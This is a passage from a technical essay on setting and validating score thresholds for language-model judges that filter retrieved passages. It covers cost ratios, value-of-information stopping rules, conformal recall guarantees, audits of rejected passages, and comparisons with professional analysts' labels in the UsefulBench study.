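Moving from the high threshold to the low one adds 152 false alarms and prevents 15 misses, so the low threshold is better if a miss does more than 152 / 15, or about ten, times as much harm as a false alarm. This agrees with the formula. Of the 167 passages that score between the two thresholds, 15 are useful, or 9%, which is the break-even probability at that ratio of harms.

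Compared with removing the filter, the low threshold avoids 760 false alarms but adds five misses. Removing the filter is therefore cheapest when a miss costs more than 152 times as much as a false alarm. When a miss costs between 10 and 152 times as much, the low threshold is the best of the three options. A bank with these options would need only a rough estimate of what each kind of error costs.

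### When the base rate changes

Now suppose the same judge, with the same error rates, scores a collection in which 200 of the 1,000 passages are useful. The low threshold still keeps 90% of the useful passages (180) and 20% of the useless ones (160), but precision rises from 19% to 53%. The high threshold keeps 120 useful passages and 32 useless ones, for a precision of 79%.

The best threshold can also differ between collections. In the second collection, moving from the high threshold to the low one adds 128 false alarms and prevents 60 misses, so the low threshold is better once a miss is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is five times as bad, the high threshold is better for the first collection and the low one for the second.

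This may seem to contradict the formula, which contains only costs. The break-even probability does stay the same, but a given usefulness score now stands for a higher probability. Elkan proves how to convert one probability into the other, provided that the useful passages resemble those in the old collection and so do the useless ones. In terms of odds, the conversion is

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds).

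The base-rate odds that a passage is useful rise from 50:950 to 200:800, a factor of 4.75. For passages that score between the two thresholds, the odds rise by the same factor, from 15:152 to 60:128, so 32% of them are useful instead of 9%.

A threshold tuned on one collection may therefore be wrong for another. People can misjudge the base rate in advance, as Redgrave's lawyers did, and it can also vary between queries on the same loan file.

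OCBC's advice to use a high threshold for targeted queries has some support. If only one passage in 1,000 is useful, moving from the high threshold to the low one adds about 160 false alarms for a 30% chance of saving that passage from being missed. The low threshold is therefore worthwhile only if missing the passage would cost more than reviewing about 530 false alarms. But at $1 a passage, that review would cost $530, and an unnoticed guarantee could cost a bank far more.

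### The value of reading one more document

The value of a passage depends on what the reader already knows, but a fixed threshold treats every miss as equally serious. Once an analyst has found the footnote that discloses a guarantee, for example, missing a second mention of it does no harm.

Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, build a rule around this point. A reader works down a ranked list, pays a cost c for each document and can stop at any time to choose between two actions. The payoff depends on the action and on the truth. For an analyst who wants to know whether a borrower has guaranteed a subsidiary's debts, the payoffs would be:

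| | Guarantee exists | No guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Act as if it exists | +B | −L_r |
| Act as if it doesn't | −L_g | +G |

Let b be the reader's current belief, meaning the probability that the guarantee exists. Acting as if it exists has the higher expected payoff when b is above

q* = (G + L_r) / (B + L_g + G + L_r).

This is the cost-ratio rule applied to the final decision instead of a single passage. B + L_g is the difference in payoff between being right and being wrong if there is a guarantee, and G + L_r is the same difference if there isn't. If B + L_g is $400,000 and G + L_r is $100,000, the threshold q* is 20%, so an analyst who thinks there is a 10% chance of a guarantee should act as if there is none.

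That decision has a 10% chance of being wrong, at a cost of $400,000. Someone who could reveal the truth would therefore save the analyst $40,000 on average. Decision theorists call this amount the expected value of perfect information (EVPI):

EVPI = the smaller of b × (B + L_g) and (1 − b) × (G + L_r).

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is largest when b equals q* and falls to zero as the reader becomes certain. No evidence can be worth more than the EVPI, so a reader should stop once the next document costs more than that.

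A single document will rarely settle the matter, so Fletcher and Stevenson multiply the EVPI by ρ, the probability that the next document contains evidence that bears on the decision. The reader continues only while

ρ × EVPI > c.

They present the left side as an upper limit on the next document's value, but it can be lower than that value. Suppose the next document has a 20% chance of disclosing the guarantee if the guarantee exists. If the analyst believes there is a 10% chance that it exists, the chance of finding the disclosure is 2%. Finding it would leave the analyst $400,000 better off, so the document is worth $8,000 on average. The formula gives 2% of $40,000, or $800, because the $40,000 already allows for the 10% chance that the guarantee exists and ρ counts that chance again. The rule can therefore stop the search too early, which is a serious fault when a miss is expensive.

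### Patent searches and medical reviews

How quickly the belief changes depends on the kind of evidence. A patent application fails if someone has already published the invention, and one earlier document (called prior art) is enough to prove it, so a reader who finds one can stop. Each document that turns out not to be prior art lowers the belief that any exists, and by more if the document looked promising. Suppose a reader starts at 50% and reads three documents that would have had a 40%, 20% and 10% chance of being prior art if any existed. If none of them is, the belief falls to about 30%.

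A systematic review combines all the studies on a medical question, such as whether a diagnostic test detects at least 75% of cases. Each study shifts the estimate a little, large studies more than small ones. No single study has to be decisive, so the review has no natural stopping point.

Fletcher and Stevenson tested their rule on 1,000 patent applications, half with known prior art and half without, and on 68 medical questions about diagnostic tests. They scaled the four payoffs to add up to 1. Net utility is the payoff minus 0.001 for each patent document read, or 0.0001 for each medical document read. These results are for q* = 0.8, where the reader needs strong evidence before abandoning a patent application or adopting a medical test.

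| Method | Documents read | Recall | Correct decisions | Net utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents: value of information | 3.4 | 8% | 89.1% | 0.225 |
| Patents: fixed number | 100 | 27% | 95.8% | 0.142 |
| Patents: recall target | 2,148 | 29% | 100% | −1.898 |
| Medicine: value of information, in batches | 465 | 38% | 94.1% | 0.223 |
| Medicine: fixed number | 184 | 48% | 86.8% | 0.210 |
| Medicine: learned from recall targets | 6,012 | 100% | 100% | −0.312 |

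The value-of-information rule had the highest net utility on both tasks, but its recall was low. The patent result is more striking because the reader usually made the right decision after three or four documents. The medical version of the rule assesses several documents together, since a single study may be too small to change the decision but a group of studies could.

The large negative figure for patents is mostly due to the cost of reading. Perfect decisions would earn an average of only 0.25 in this test, while reading 2,148 documents at 0.001 each costs 2.148. If a document costs $5 to read, that rate means the four payoffs add up to $5,000, which is little for a patent. Fletcher and Stevenson tried other costs per document, from 0.0001 to 1, and their rule's shortfall against the best method stayed nearly constant.

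The 89% figure also doesn't show which decisions were wrong. When q* is 0.8 and the starting belief is 50%, the reader files the application unless prior art turns up, so every error is a missed piece of prior art. The rule got 109 of the 1,000 applications wrong, all among the 500 with prior art, so it missed the prior art in 22% of those 500.

A q* of 0.2, where missing the prior art is the more serious error, is closer to the bank's problem. At that setting, the simplest version of the rule read 5.5 documents on average and made the right decision 83% of the time. The published utilities imply that it missed prior art in only about 3% of the cases that had some but wrongly abandoned about 30% of the good applications, which is consistent with the payoffs. In the medical test with the same q*, however, reading 100 documents did better than any version of the rule (0.236 against 0.196 for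 the best one).

More reading can be worth the cost when the stakes are high. Another patent method read 1,621 documents and decided correctly 99.5% of the time. Compared with the value-of-information rule at q* = 0.8, it read about 156 more documents for each extra percentage point of accuracy, although the figure in the paper's text is in the thousands. At $5 per document, each point costs $780. If a wrong decision costs $400,000, as in the guarantee example, lowering the chance of one by a percentage point is worth $4,000.

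The patent test also suited the rule because half the applications had prior art, which matched the rule's starting probability of 50%. A bank would have to estimate how often borrowers have undisclosed guarantees, and if its estimate were too low, its analysts would stop too soon.

A simpler method, from Fletcher and Stevenson's *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026), doesn't use payoffs. It stops the review once the 95% confidence interval for a diagnostic test's accuracy lies entirely above or below the required level. On 135 medical questions, the decision matched the one based on all the evidence 97% of the time for false-positive rates and 92.6% for sensitivity, the share of cases a test detects. Recall, the share of relevant studies found, was only 31% and 42%, respectively. But because the method checks the interval after every relevant study, it is more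 likely to stop on a chance result than if it checked only once. It also treats both kinds of wrong decision as equally bad.

A litigant can't stop after finding one responsive document, because the other side has asked for all of them. Recall is therefore part of the task. A credit analyst may need one passage or several, depending on the question. One footnote can prove that a guarantee exists, but the reasons inventories doubled may be spread over several reports.

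### Calibrated probabilities and comparable costs

The cost-ratio rule needs calibrated probabilities. Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so a passage is worth reading if its probability of being useful is above about 9%. If the judge assigns 5% to passages that are useful 15% of the time, the system will drop them all, even though their true probability is above the threshold. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) makes the general point that fixed cost thresholds cannot guarantee error rates when probabilities are overconfident or otherwise poorly calibrated.

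Fletcher and Stevenson used labelled training data to convert search scores into probabilities, and report expected calibration errors of 0.0004 and 0.0002. Nearly all the documents were irrelevant and had probabilities close to zero, so these low averages are weak evidence of good calibration for the few documents at the top of the list, where the reader decides whether to stop.

When the judge ranks passages well but its probabilities are wrong, the threshold can be chosen using labelled examples. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes trying every possible threshold on these examples and keeping the one with the lowest total cost. The scores then don't have to be probabilities, but the labelled examples need roughly the same base rate as the new documents.

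Costs are harder to estimate than probabilities. Among the three experts whom Oard and colleagues consulted, the cost of wrongly treating a document as legally privileged ranged from $1 to $150. The experts may not disagree, since each had a different case in mind, but a single default cost would be badly wrong for some cases. A missed drug interaction has no market price. It may be easier to ask a doctor or an analyst how many useless passages they would read to find one more useful one, because the answer is the cost ratio.

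### Duplicates and passages that work only together

The rule also treats each passage independently of the others. Robertson (1977), in *THE PROBABILITY RANKING PRINCIPLE IN IR*, called this the main weakness of ranking documents by their probability of relevance or usefulness. Gordon and Lenk (1992), in *When is the probability ranking principle suboptimal?*, list independence as one of three conditions for such a ranking to be optimal, along with calibration and certainty about the probabilities.

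*Retrieval as Traversal* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, defines two items as redundant if seeing one lowers the value of the other, and complementary if seeing one raises it. For example, if two annual reports both disclose the guarantee, the second disclosure adds almost nothing. But if one passage says that the company guarantees the debts of "the entities listed in note 31", and note 31 is a bare list of names, neither passage answers the question without the other.

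Duplicate passages make a high threshold safer, while complementary passages are a reason to lower it. At the high threshold in the 1,000-passage example, each useful passage has a 60% chance of being kept. If either of two passages is enough to establish a fact, and the judge's errors on them are independent, the analyst gets the fact 84% of the time. If both are needed, the chance falls to 36%. At the low threshold, the figures are 99% and 81%. The benefit of duplicates is probably smaller in practice, because a judge that rejects one vaguely worded passage is likely to reject its near copy.

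Researchers have found the same problem in other kinds of search. *RepoShapley* (2026), a paper on code completion, gives the example of an interface and its implementation, where one piece of code can be uninformative alone but essential with the other. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval*, tested 12 methods of selecting documents from search results. A language model graded each selection on criteria that included repetition, contradiction and whether the documents together covered the answer. On questions that require facts from several documents, the two methods that chose documents as a set scored highest, but the better one scored only about 46 out of 100.

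Lowering the threshold helps only if both passages in a complementary pair score above 0 on their own. On a scale from 0 to 2, the sentence that mentions note 31 might get a 1. The list of names would probably get a 0, and a threshold low enough to keep it would keep every passage.

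## Setting a threshold from labelled examples

A team can choose a threshold by testing the judge on passages that people have labelled, even if the judge's scores aren't reliable as probabilities. Using the labels, the team can count how many useful passages each threshold would keep. With enough labels, it can also put a limit on how many useful passages the judge is likely to miss in new documents at a given threshold.

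### Reading a threshold off a curve

Systematic reviews are a good source of labelled examples, because researchers record which papers they accept and reject after reading the titles and abstracts. Huotala, Kuutila and Mäntylä (2025), in *SESR-Eval*, collected 34,528 of these decisions from 24 reviews in software engineering. They gave the same abstracts and selection criteria to nine language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

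Each model rated every paper's relevance from 1 to 7. A threshold of 1 keeps every paper, so recall is 100% and precision equals the base rate of 12%. At a threshold of 7, average recall falls to 23%, while precision rises only to 50%.

A team reads a threshold off such a curve by choosing the lowest recall it can accept and taking the highest threshold that still gives that recall. Huotala and colleagues considered a filter useful if it had recall of at least 95% and precision of around 50%. No threshold on the average curve met both conditions, because precision reached 50% only at the top of the scale.

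The average curve is also a poor guide to any particular review. When the models gave yes/no answers, their average recall was 28% on one review and 86% on another. Accuracy varied more between reviews than between models.

Some teams choose a threshold without labels, using only the distribution of the scores. Nyyssölä, Bin Mazhar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards LLM Accelerated Rapid Reviews for Software Tool Discovery*, had two models estimate the probability that each of 3,233 abstracts belonged in their review. They sorted the abstracts by average score and set the threshold at the "elbow", where the scores began to drop steeply, at about 0.90. This kept 569 abstracts.

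To check the result, they labelled 193 kept and 193 rejected abstracts, and reported a precision of 93% and a recall of 91%. The recall figure is too high, because rejected abstracts made up half of the sample but 82% of the collection. The published figures imply that 18 of the 193 rejected abstracts were relevant. At that rate, the filter rejected about 250 relevant abstracts across the whole collection and kept about 530, for a recall of 68%. That may be good enough for a quick survey of software tools, but a bank or a law firm would want to know about the 32% of relevant documents that such a filter missed. An elbow marks where the scores fall, and many useful passages may score below it.

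### Conformal thresholds

Split conformal prediction is a method of choosing a threshold that comes with a guarantee about recall. It has four steps:

1. People label a set of passages, and the team sets aside the useful ones.
2. The judge scores these useful passages.
3. The team sorts the scores from highest to lowest and counts down to position (n + 1) × t, rounded up, where n is the number of useful passages and t is the target recall. The score at that position is the threshold.
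4. The system keeps every new passage that scores at or above the threshold.

With 99 useful examples and a target of 90%, the position in the ranking is (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th highest score is 0.62, the threshold is 0.62.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. The 99 scores divide the scale into 100 intervals, including the one above the highest score and the one below the lowest. If a new useful passage comes from the same source as the examples, its score is equally likely to fall into any of the intervals. Ninety of the intervals are above the 90th highest score, so the system keeps the new passage with 90% probability. Tied scores can only raise this probability.

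The guarantee holds even if the scores are uncalibrated or poor. With a poor judge, though, the threshold will be so low that most of the useless passages get through too. The method also doesn't determine what recall a team should aim for, which depends on the consequences of missing useful passages and of keeping useless ones.

The team needs at least nine useful examples for a target of 90% recall, and at least 99 for a target of 99%. With fewer, the position in step 3 is beyond the end of the list, and the system has to keep every passage. If 10% of passages are useful, the team would have to label about 990 randomly chosen passages to find 99 useful ones.

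The 90% is also an average over the sets of examples that the team might have drawn. With 99 examples, the true recall of any one threshold has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky team could end up with 85%. To be about 97% certain that recall is at least 90%, the team can set the threshold at the 95th highest score instead of the 90th.

### A test on search results

In *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (2025), Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues tested conformal thresholds on two research collections, NeuCLIR and RAGTIME. They cut the documents into passages of about 500 characters and scored them in two ways. GPT-4o rated each passage's relevance from 0 to 1, and an embedding model measured its similarity to the query. They set the thresholds on one group of topics and tested them on another.

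The table gives the results for NeuCLIR. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote answers from the remaining passages, and the answer score is an F1 measure of the facts in those answers.

| Target recall | Removed, embeddings | Removed, judge | Answer score, embeddings | Answer score, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 0% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 95% | 22.2% | 46.5% | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 35.0% | 58.0% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
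| 80% | 52.8% | 57.8% | 0.68 | 0.68 |

At the 95% target, the judge removed twice as much text as the embeddings did. The answers improved slightly at the two higher targets, and the small drop at 80% was within the margin of error.

Chakraborty and colleagues report that both methods met every target from 60% to 95%, but their other figures cast doubt on the judge's result at 90%. The judge used only a few distinct scores, so many passages had the same score, and a threshold has to keep or drop all of them together, as with the two cut-offs in the litigation tool. They describe the judge's recall as flat at around 85% to 87% over part of the range. The judge also removed almost the same amount of text at the 90% and 80% targets, which suggests the same threshold for both. If so, its recall was probably about 86% in both cases, which is above the 80% target but below the 90% one.

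Two common shortcuts did worse on NeuCLIR. Keeping the top 30 passages for each query removed 30% of the text but kept only 76% of the relevant passages, and keeping the top 25 kept 68%. A fixed number doesn't account for how many relevant passages each query has. Keeping 30 discards at least ten relevant passages when a query has 40, and includes at least 28 irrelevant ones when it has two.

The other shortcut is a fixed cut-off on cosine similarity, the usual measure of closeness between embeddings. A cut-off of 0.50 removed 35% of the text and kept an average of 76% of each query's relevant passages. At 0.60, the average fell to 43%.

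The comparison with cosine cut-offs is weaker evidence against the conformal method than it appears. A conformal threshold on embedding scores is a fixed cosine cut-off, and the one for the 90% target also removed 35% of the text, so it was probably close to 0.50. The recall figures may differ because the 76% is an average that weights every query equally, while the conformal figure is calculated over passages pooled from all queries, so queries with many relevant passages count for more. The conformal method's advantage is that it sets the cut-off from labelled data instead of by guesswork.

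### Where the guarantee fails

A conformal threshold guarantees recall on average, so it can keep 90% of all useful passages and still lose every useful passage for some queries. With the cosine cut-off of 0.50, recall had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between queries. At a bank, a question about inventories may have a dozen useful passages with high scores, while a question about guarantees has one vague footnote. Questions about inventories would dominate the average. The bank could set a separate threshold for questions about guarantees, but it would need enough labelled useful passages for those questions alone.

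The guarantee also requires the labelled and new passages to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Examples from English annual reports may not be exchangeable with passages from Chinese industry reports. Passages found by the same query also tend to resemble each other, so 99 useful examples from five queries provide less information than 99 from 99 queries.

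A change in the base rate does not lower recall if the useful passages still look the same, because the method sets the threshold from useful examples only. The change will still affect precision.

The labels in this test came from Llama 3.3 70B, and people reviewed 10% of them. The guarantee therefore covers the passages that Llama labelled relevant. If Llama did not label a vaguely worded footnote as relevant, the threshold was not designed to keep it, and the test did not count its loss as an error. Llama also wrote the answers, so its labels may have favoured passages that it could use easily. A bank needs labels from analysts if it wants the guarantee to cover what its analysts find useful.

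### Sending uncertain cases to people

A filter can keep passages with high scores, drop those with low scores and send the rest to a person. This requires choosing two thresholds instead of one.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) tested a similar idea in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, where the judge's task was instead to decide whether answers to factual questions were correct. The judge first gave a verdict without search results. If its confidence, measured from its token probabilities, was too low, the software ran a web search and the judge tried again with the results. If its confidence was still too low, it abstained and left the case for a person. The researchers used labelled examples to set the confidence required at each stage, to keep the error rate among the judge's verdicts below a chosen limit.

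Error rates stayed within the limit in every test, even though the four judges were small models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. But when the limit was strict, people had to decide most cases. The table shows the share of cases that the largest judge, Qwen3-14B, decided when it assessed a smaller model's answers to two sets of questions.

| Limit on errors | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 2% |
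| 10% | 78% | 26% |
| 20% | 100% | 86% |

The web search made a large difference. Without it, the judge could decide only 35% of the HotpotQA cases at the 20% limit.

Badshah and colleagues did not have people review the abstentions, so the combined accuracy of the judge and human reviewers is unknown. Their proof applies to thresholds fixed in advance, but their main method tries many pairs of thresholds on the same examples and picks the pair that lets the judge decide most often. They report a stricter version that corrects for this.

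A passage filter's error limit should apply only to useful passages. When these are rare, a judge could meet a limit on errors across all passages by rejecting everything. For example, a bank could use the conformal method to set the lower threshold for 99% recall and have analysts check every passage that scores between the lower and upper thresholds.

### Auditing the rejected passages

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that a team can't put a limit on what a filter misses without reading some of the passages it rejects. However many kept passages the team labels, those labels can't rule out that every rejected passage is useful, or that none is.

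If a random sample of n rejected passages contains no useful ones, the team can be 95% confident that the share of useful passages among all those rejected is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This gives 5% for a sample of 59, 1% for 299 and 0.5% for 598, so 300 passages seemed a sensible sample for OCBC.

As with elusion in litigation, a low figure doesn't guarantee high recall. To estimate recall, a team also has to sample the kept passages.

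Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which the filter keeps 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. An auditor reads 300 of the 70,000 rejected sentences and finds none relevant, then reads 500 of the kept sentences and finds 100 relevant. The auditor can be 95% confident that the filter missed at most 853 relevant sentences and kept at least 4,983, so recall is at least 4,983 / (4,983 + 853), or about 85%. If one of the 300 rejected sentences had been relevant, the lower bound on recall would have been 79%, and with two it would have been 75%.

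Audits like this can detect a filter that loses many useful passages, but they can't rule out the loss of a few. An auditor would have to read about 18,000 of the 70,000 rejected sentences, and find no useful ones, to be 95% sure that the filter has missed fewer than ten. To be equally sure that it has missed none, the auditor would have to read 66,500.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that any audit with the same guarantee needs a sample of a similar order of magnitude, even if the auditor uses each label to choose what to read next. For ten missed sentences, an audit that always passes a perfect filter would require reading at least 6,650 sentences on average. When one missed footnote could sink a loan, a sampling audit therefore offers limited reassurance.

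These calculations assume that the auditor never makes a mistake. If the auditor recognises only 80% of the useful passages, the limit on the miss rate has to be divided by 0.8, so 1% becomes 1.25%.

The team must also finalise the filter before looking at the audit labels. Suppose an audit finds two useful passages among those rejected, and the team lowers the threshold just enough to keep them. The same sample now contains no misses, but only because the team used it to choose the threshold. The team therefore needs a fresh sample to audit the new filter.

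A team can avoid repeated audits by listing several thresholds and a maximum miss rate in advance. The team tests the lowest threshold first, moves up until one fails, and uses the last one that passed. Because the order is fixed, testing several thresholds does not weaken the guarantee on the miss rate.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

The best threshold can depend on the base rate, and a bank may want to estimate the base rate for each new loan file without labelling every one. The share of passages that the judge keeps is a biased estimate, because the judge keeps some useless passages and drops some useful ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula from 1978, originally for medical tests:

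base rate = (share kept + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of useless passages the judge drops. A team estimates both from labelled examples.

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and keeps 400 of the 1,000 passages in a new file. The base rate is then (0.4 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17%, so the file has about 167 useful passages. The judge kept about 150 of them, along with about 250 useless ones, and missed about 17, which the formula can't identify.

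The estimate can be very uncertain. If the sensitivity and specificity each come from 100 labelled passages, the 95% confidence interval for the base rate runs from about 1% to 29%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because a small error in it greatly changes the expected number of false alarms. With 1,000 labelled useless passages instead of 100, the interval narrows to between 10% and 24%. Useless passages are easy to find, so the extra work is mainly labelling them.

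If the bank cared only about this file, it would do better to label 200 randomly chosen passages from it, which would give an interval of about 12% to 22%. The correction is worthwhile when the bank can reuse the labelled examples for many files.

The examples can be reused because the formula still works when the base rate changes, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Some other corrections lack this property, including the one in *PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026). *PRECISE* estimated the precision of a product search at Amazon from 100 queries labelled by people and about 8,400 labelled by a judge. Its method measures the difference between the judge's average and the human average on the 100 queries, then adjusts the judge's overall figure by that amount.

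That works well if the labelled queries are a random sample of the rest. But suppose a bank applied a simple version of it using labelled examples, half of them useful. The judge in the example above would keep 60% of them, 10 points too many. If the bank subtracted those 10 points from the 40% the judge keeps in the new file, it would estimate a base rate of 30%, nearly twice the true figure. Lee and colleagues found the same kind of bias in simulations.

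### When a threshold stops being valid

All of these methods rely on the judge behaving the same way on new passages as on the labelled ones, and a change of model can alter that behaviour. In tests by Huotala and colleagues, GPT-4.1 found 63% of the relevant papers, while the cheaper GPT-4.1 mini found 43% with the same prompt and papers. The smaller model was more accurate overall (90% against 83%) because it rejected more of the irrelevant papers, so a team that compared only accuracy would have seen the switch as an improvement.

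A new prompt or scale can have a similar effect, since it changes what each score means. If a new prompt defines the top grade more strictly, a threshold at that grade will drop passages it used to keep.

Changes in the documents matter less if the passages stay similar in kind. Badshah and colleagues repeated their web searches after about three months, when many of the top results had changed, and the old thresholds still kept errors within the limit. But recall varies widely between systematic reviews, so a threshold set on one subject may fail badly on another.

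A threshold is valid only for one combination of model version, prompt, scale and document population. After a change of model, a team can usually keep its human labels, because they describe the passages and not the judge. It only has to rescore the labelled passages with the new model and recalculate the threshold. This is cheap. In tests by Huotala and colleagues, the most expensive model cost about $37 for an average review of roughly 1,400 abstracts. The team needs new labels for a new kind of document, and also for a new prompt if it used the old labels to write that prompt.

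## Tests against the labels of professional analysts

A threshold chosen from labelled examples reflects the opinions of whoever labelled them. For high-stakes documents, the natural labellers are professionals who read such documents in their work. Researchers have compared language models with sustainability analysts, government auditors and other specialist readers. The results depend heavily on how the researchers picked the passages, defined the grades and measured agreement.

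### Relevance as a substitute for usefulness

*UsefulBench* is the most direct of these tests, because the same three analysts graded every passage for both relevance and usefulness. The passages came from 15 sustainability reports by companies in 10 industries, and the 64 queries covered subjects such as energy efficiency and green IT. Each analyst first read the reports alone and picked out passages for each query. The three then met to discuss the passages and agreed on final grades for all 1,061.

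| | Usefulness 0 | Usefulness 1 | Usefulness 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance 0 | 167 | 0 | 0 | 167 |
| Relevance 1 | 87 | 133 | 22 | 242 |
| Relevance 2 | 9 | 243 | 400 | 652 |
| Total | 263 | 376 | 422 | 1,061 |

A perfect relevance filter that kept exactly the 652 passages with the top relevance grade would catch 400 of the 422 highly useful passages (95%), but only 61% of the passages it kept would be highly useful. Lowering the relevance threshold to 1 would catch all 422, but they would make up 47% of the 894 passages kept.

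So on these passages, filtering by relevance loses little evidence, and its main drawback is extra reading. The extra reading would be greater on a whole report. Schimanski and colleagues also built a larger dataset that matches every passage in each report with every query for that report. The 422 highly useful pairs make up about 0.8% of its more than 53,000 pairs.

### GPT-4.1's grades

Schimanski and colleagues used three sizes of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, to grade the 1,061 passages. The table gives the results for the largest. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three grades. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen useful passage scores higher than a randomly chosen useless one, so random guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1.

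| | Relevance | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.649 | 0.659 |
| F1 for the top grade | 0.834 | 0.704 |
| F1 for the top grade if every passage got a 2 | 0.761 | 0.569 |
| AUROC | 0.932 | 0.852 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.097 | 0.170 |

GPT-4.1's macro F1 was about the same for relevance and usefulness. But it was worse at recognising highly useful passages than highly relevant ones, and a filter that looks for key evidence depends on the top grade. This is partly because highly useful passages are rarer, so even a judge that gave every passage a 2 would score lower on usefulness, as the third row shows.

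The analysts' relevance grades predicted usefulness better than GPT-4.1 did. Treating every passage they graded 2 for relevance as highly useful gives an F1 of 0.745, compared with 0.704 for GPT-4.1 when the prompt asked about usefulness directly. A system that judged relevance as well as these analysts would therefore find highly useful passages slightly better than GPT-4.1 does, without being asked about usefulness.

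Model size mattered more for judging usefulness than for judging relevance. On the top usefulness grade, 2, GPT-4.1 mini had an F1 of 0.634 and GPT-4.1 nano had only 0.226. Nano's score was far below the 0.569 that results from giving every passage a 2. A bank that switched to nano to save money could lose most of the passages it wanted.

### Calibration and the middle grade

To measure calibration, Schimanski and colleagues weighted the digits by token probability, rescaled them to run from 0 to 1 and compared them with the analysts' labels.

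The middle grade, 1, makes the resulting errors hard to interpret. Expected calibration error normally compares scores with yes/no outcomes, and the paper doesn't specify whether a passage graded 1 counts as a yes or a no. Either way, even a judge that gave every passage the analysts' own grade with complete certainty would have a calibration error. Its 1s would become 0.5 after rescaling, but those passages would all count as yes or all count as no, so each score would be off by 0.5. Since 376 of the 1,061 passages have a usefulness grade of 1, the judge's calibration error for usefulness would be 0.177. For relevance, with 242 such passages, it would be 0.114.

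GPT-4.1's errors of 0.170 and 0.097 are slightly lower than the flawless judge's. Unless the researchers rescaled the analysts' grades in the same way, GPT-4.1's higher error on usefulness may come mainly from the larger number of middle grades, and so is weak evidence that the model is overconfident there. A bank that needs calibrated probabilities could avoid the problem by asking a yes/no question.

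### Ranking a whole report

On the larger dataset, Schimanski and colleagues ranked all the passages in each report for each query. They measured the result with nDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the passages with the best grades come first. For usefulness, over the top ten places, the scores were:

| Method | nDCG |
|---|---|
| BGE-M3 (embedding search) | 0.478 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.466 |
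| GPT-4.1 | 0.464 |
| Keyword search | 0.423 |
| OpenAI's larger embedding model | 0.344 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.280 |

A free embedding model did slightly better than the best judges, and the choice of embedding model mattered more than the choice between embeddings and a judge. Only GPT-4.1 mini was clearly better at ranking passages for usefulness than for relevance (0.466 against 0.436), although the paper concludes that this is true of judges in general. GPT-4.1 scored the same on both, and GPT-4.1 nano did worse on usefulness.

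The paper's columns for precision and recall appear to be swapped. Its "precision" for the top 20 passages is around 70%, which is impossible when the analysts marked an average of 3.3 passages per query as useful. If so, the top 20 contained about 71% of the useful passages for both BGE-M3 and GPT-4.1, and an analyst who read only those 20 would miss more than a quarter of the evidence.

These scores may be too low for every method. The analysts may have stopped marking passages once they had enough information on a query, and the dataset counts any useful passage they skipped as useless. The researchers also didn't test GPT-4.1 on passages that an embedding search had already selected. A system like OCBC's works in that order, and a judge could add more after a search than when it ranks a whole report alone.

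### Fifty disagreements

Two of the analysts independently reviewed 50 cases to find out why GPT-4.1 and the analysts disagreed. One attributed 64% of the cases to clear model errors, 30% to vague descriptions or missing expert knowledge, and only 6% to mistakes in the human labels. The other's figures were 62%, 30% and 8%. The two reviewers agreed on 94% of the cases.

The examples of missing knowledge are ordinary. One company had made video calls more attractive to its staff, which the analysts counted as a measure to reduce business travel. Another described planting forests. The analysts considered this a highly effective way to reduce the carbon footprint, but the model gave it a lower grade. The analysts also had a separate query for environmental certificates, so they didn't count a certificate as evidence of energy efficiency, even though companies often present it that way. A prompt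 could include conventions like this last one, but someone would have to think of adding them.

The split between model errors and human errors is less reliable than the 94% agreement suggests. The reviewers had helped set the original labels, and they could see which label was human and which came from GPT-4.1. Both made it easier for them to side with the human label. A fairer review would have used outside analysts and hidden the source of each label.

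### Examples and fine-tuning

Schimanski and colleagues tried several ways to improve the grades. Asking about relevance and usefulness in the same prompt made almost no difference, but it halved the number of calls. Describing each query more specifically made the grades slightly worse. Removing the lists of typical keywords lowered the calibration error, from 0.216 to 0.119 for GPT-4.1 mini, but slightly lowered that model's F1.

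Two other methods use the analysts' labels directly. One adds labelled examples to the prompt, and the other is fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's internal parameters. The researchers used nine reports for examples and training and tested the results on the other six. These are the results for usefulness:

| | Macro F1 | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no examples | 0.605 | 0.173 | 0.829 |
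| GPT-4.1, ten similar examples | 0.628 | 0.217 | 0.836 |
| Ministral 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.434 | 0.262 | 0.605 |
| Ministral 8B, after fine-tuning | 0.639 | 0.342 | 0.871 |

Both methods improved the grades and worsened calibration. Fine-tuning had the larger effect. Training on only 586 labelled passages raised Ministral 8B, a small open model, from well below GPT-4.1 to slightly above it.

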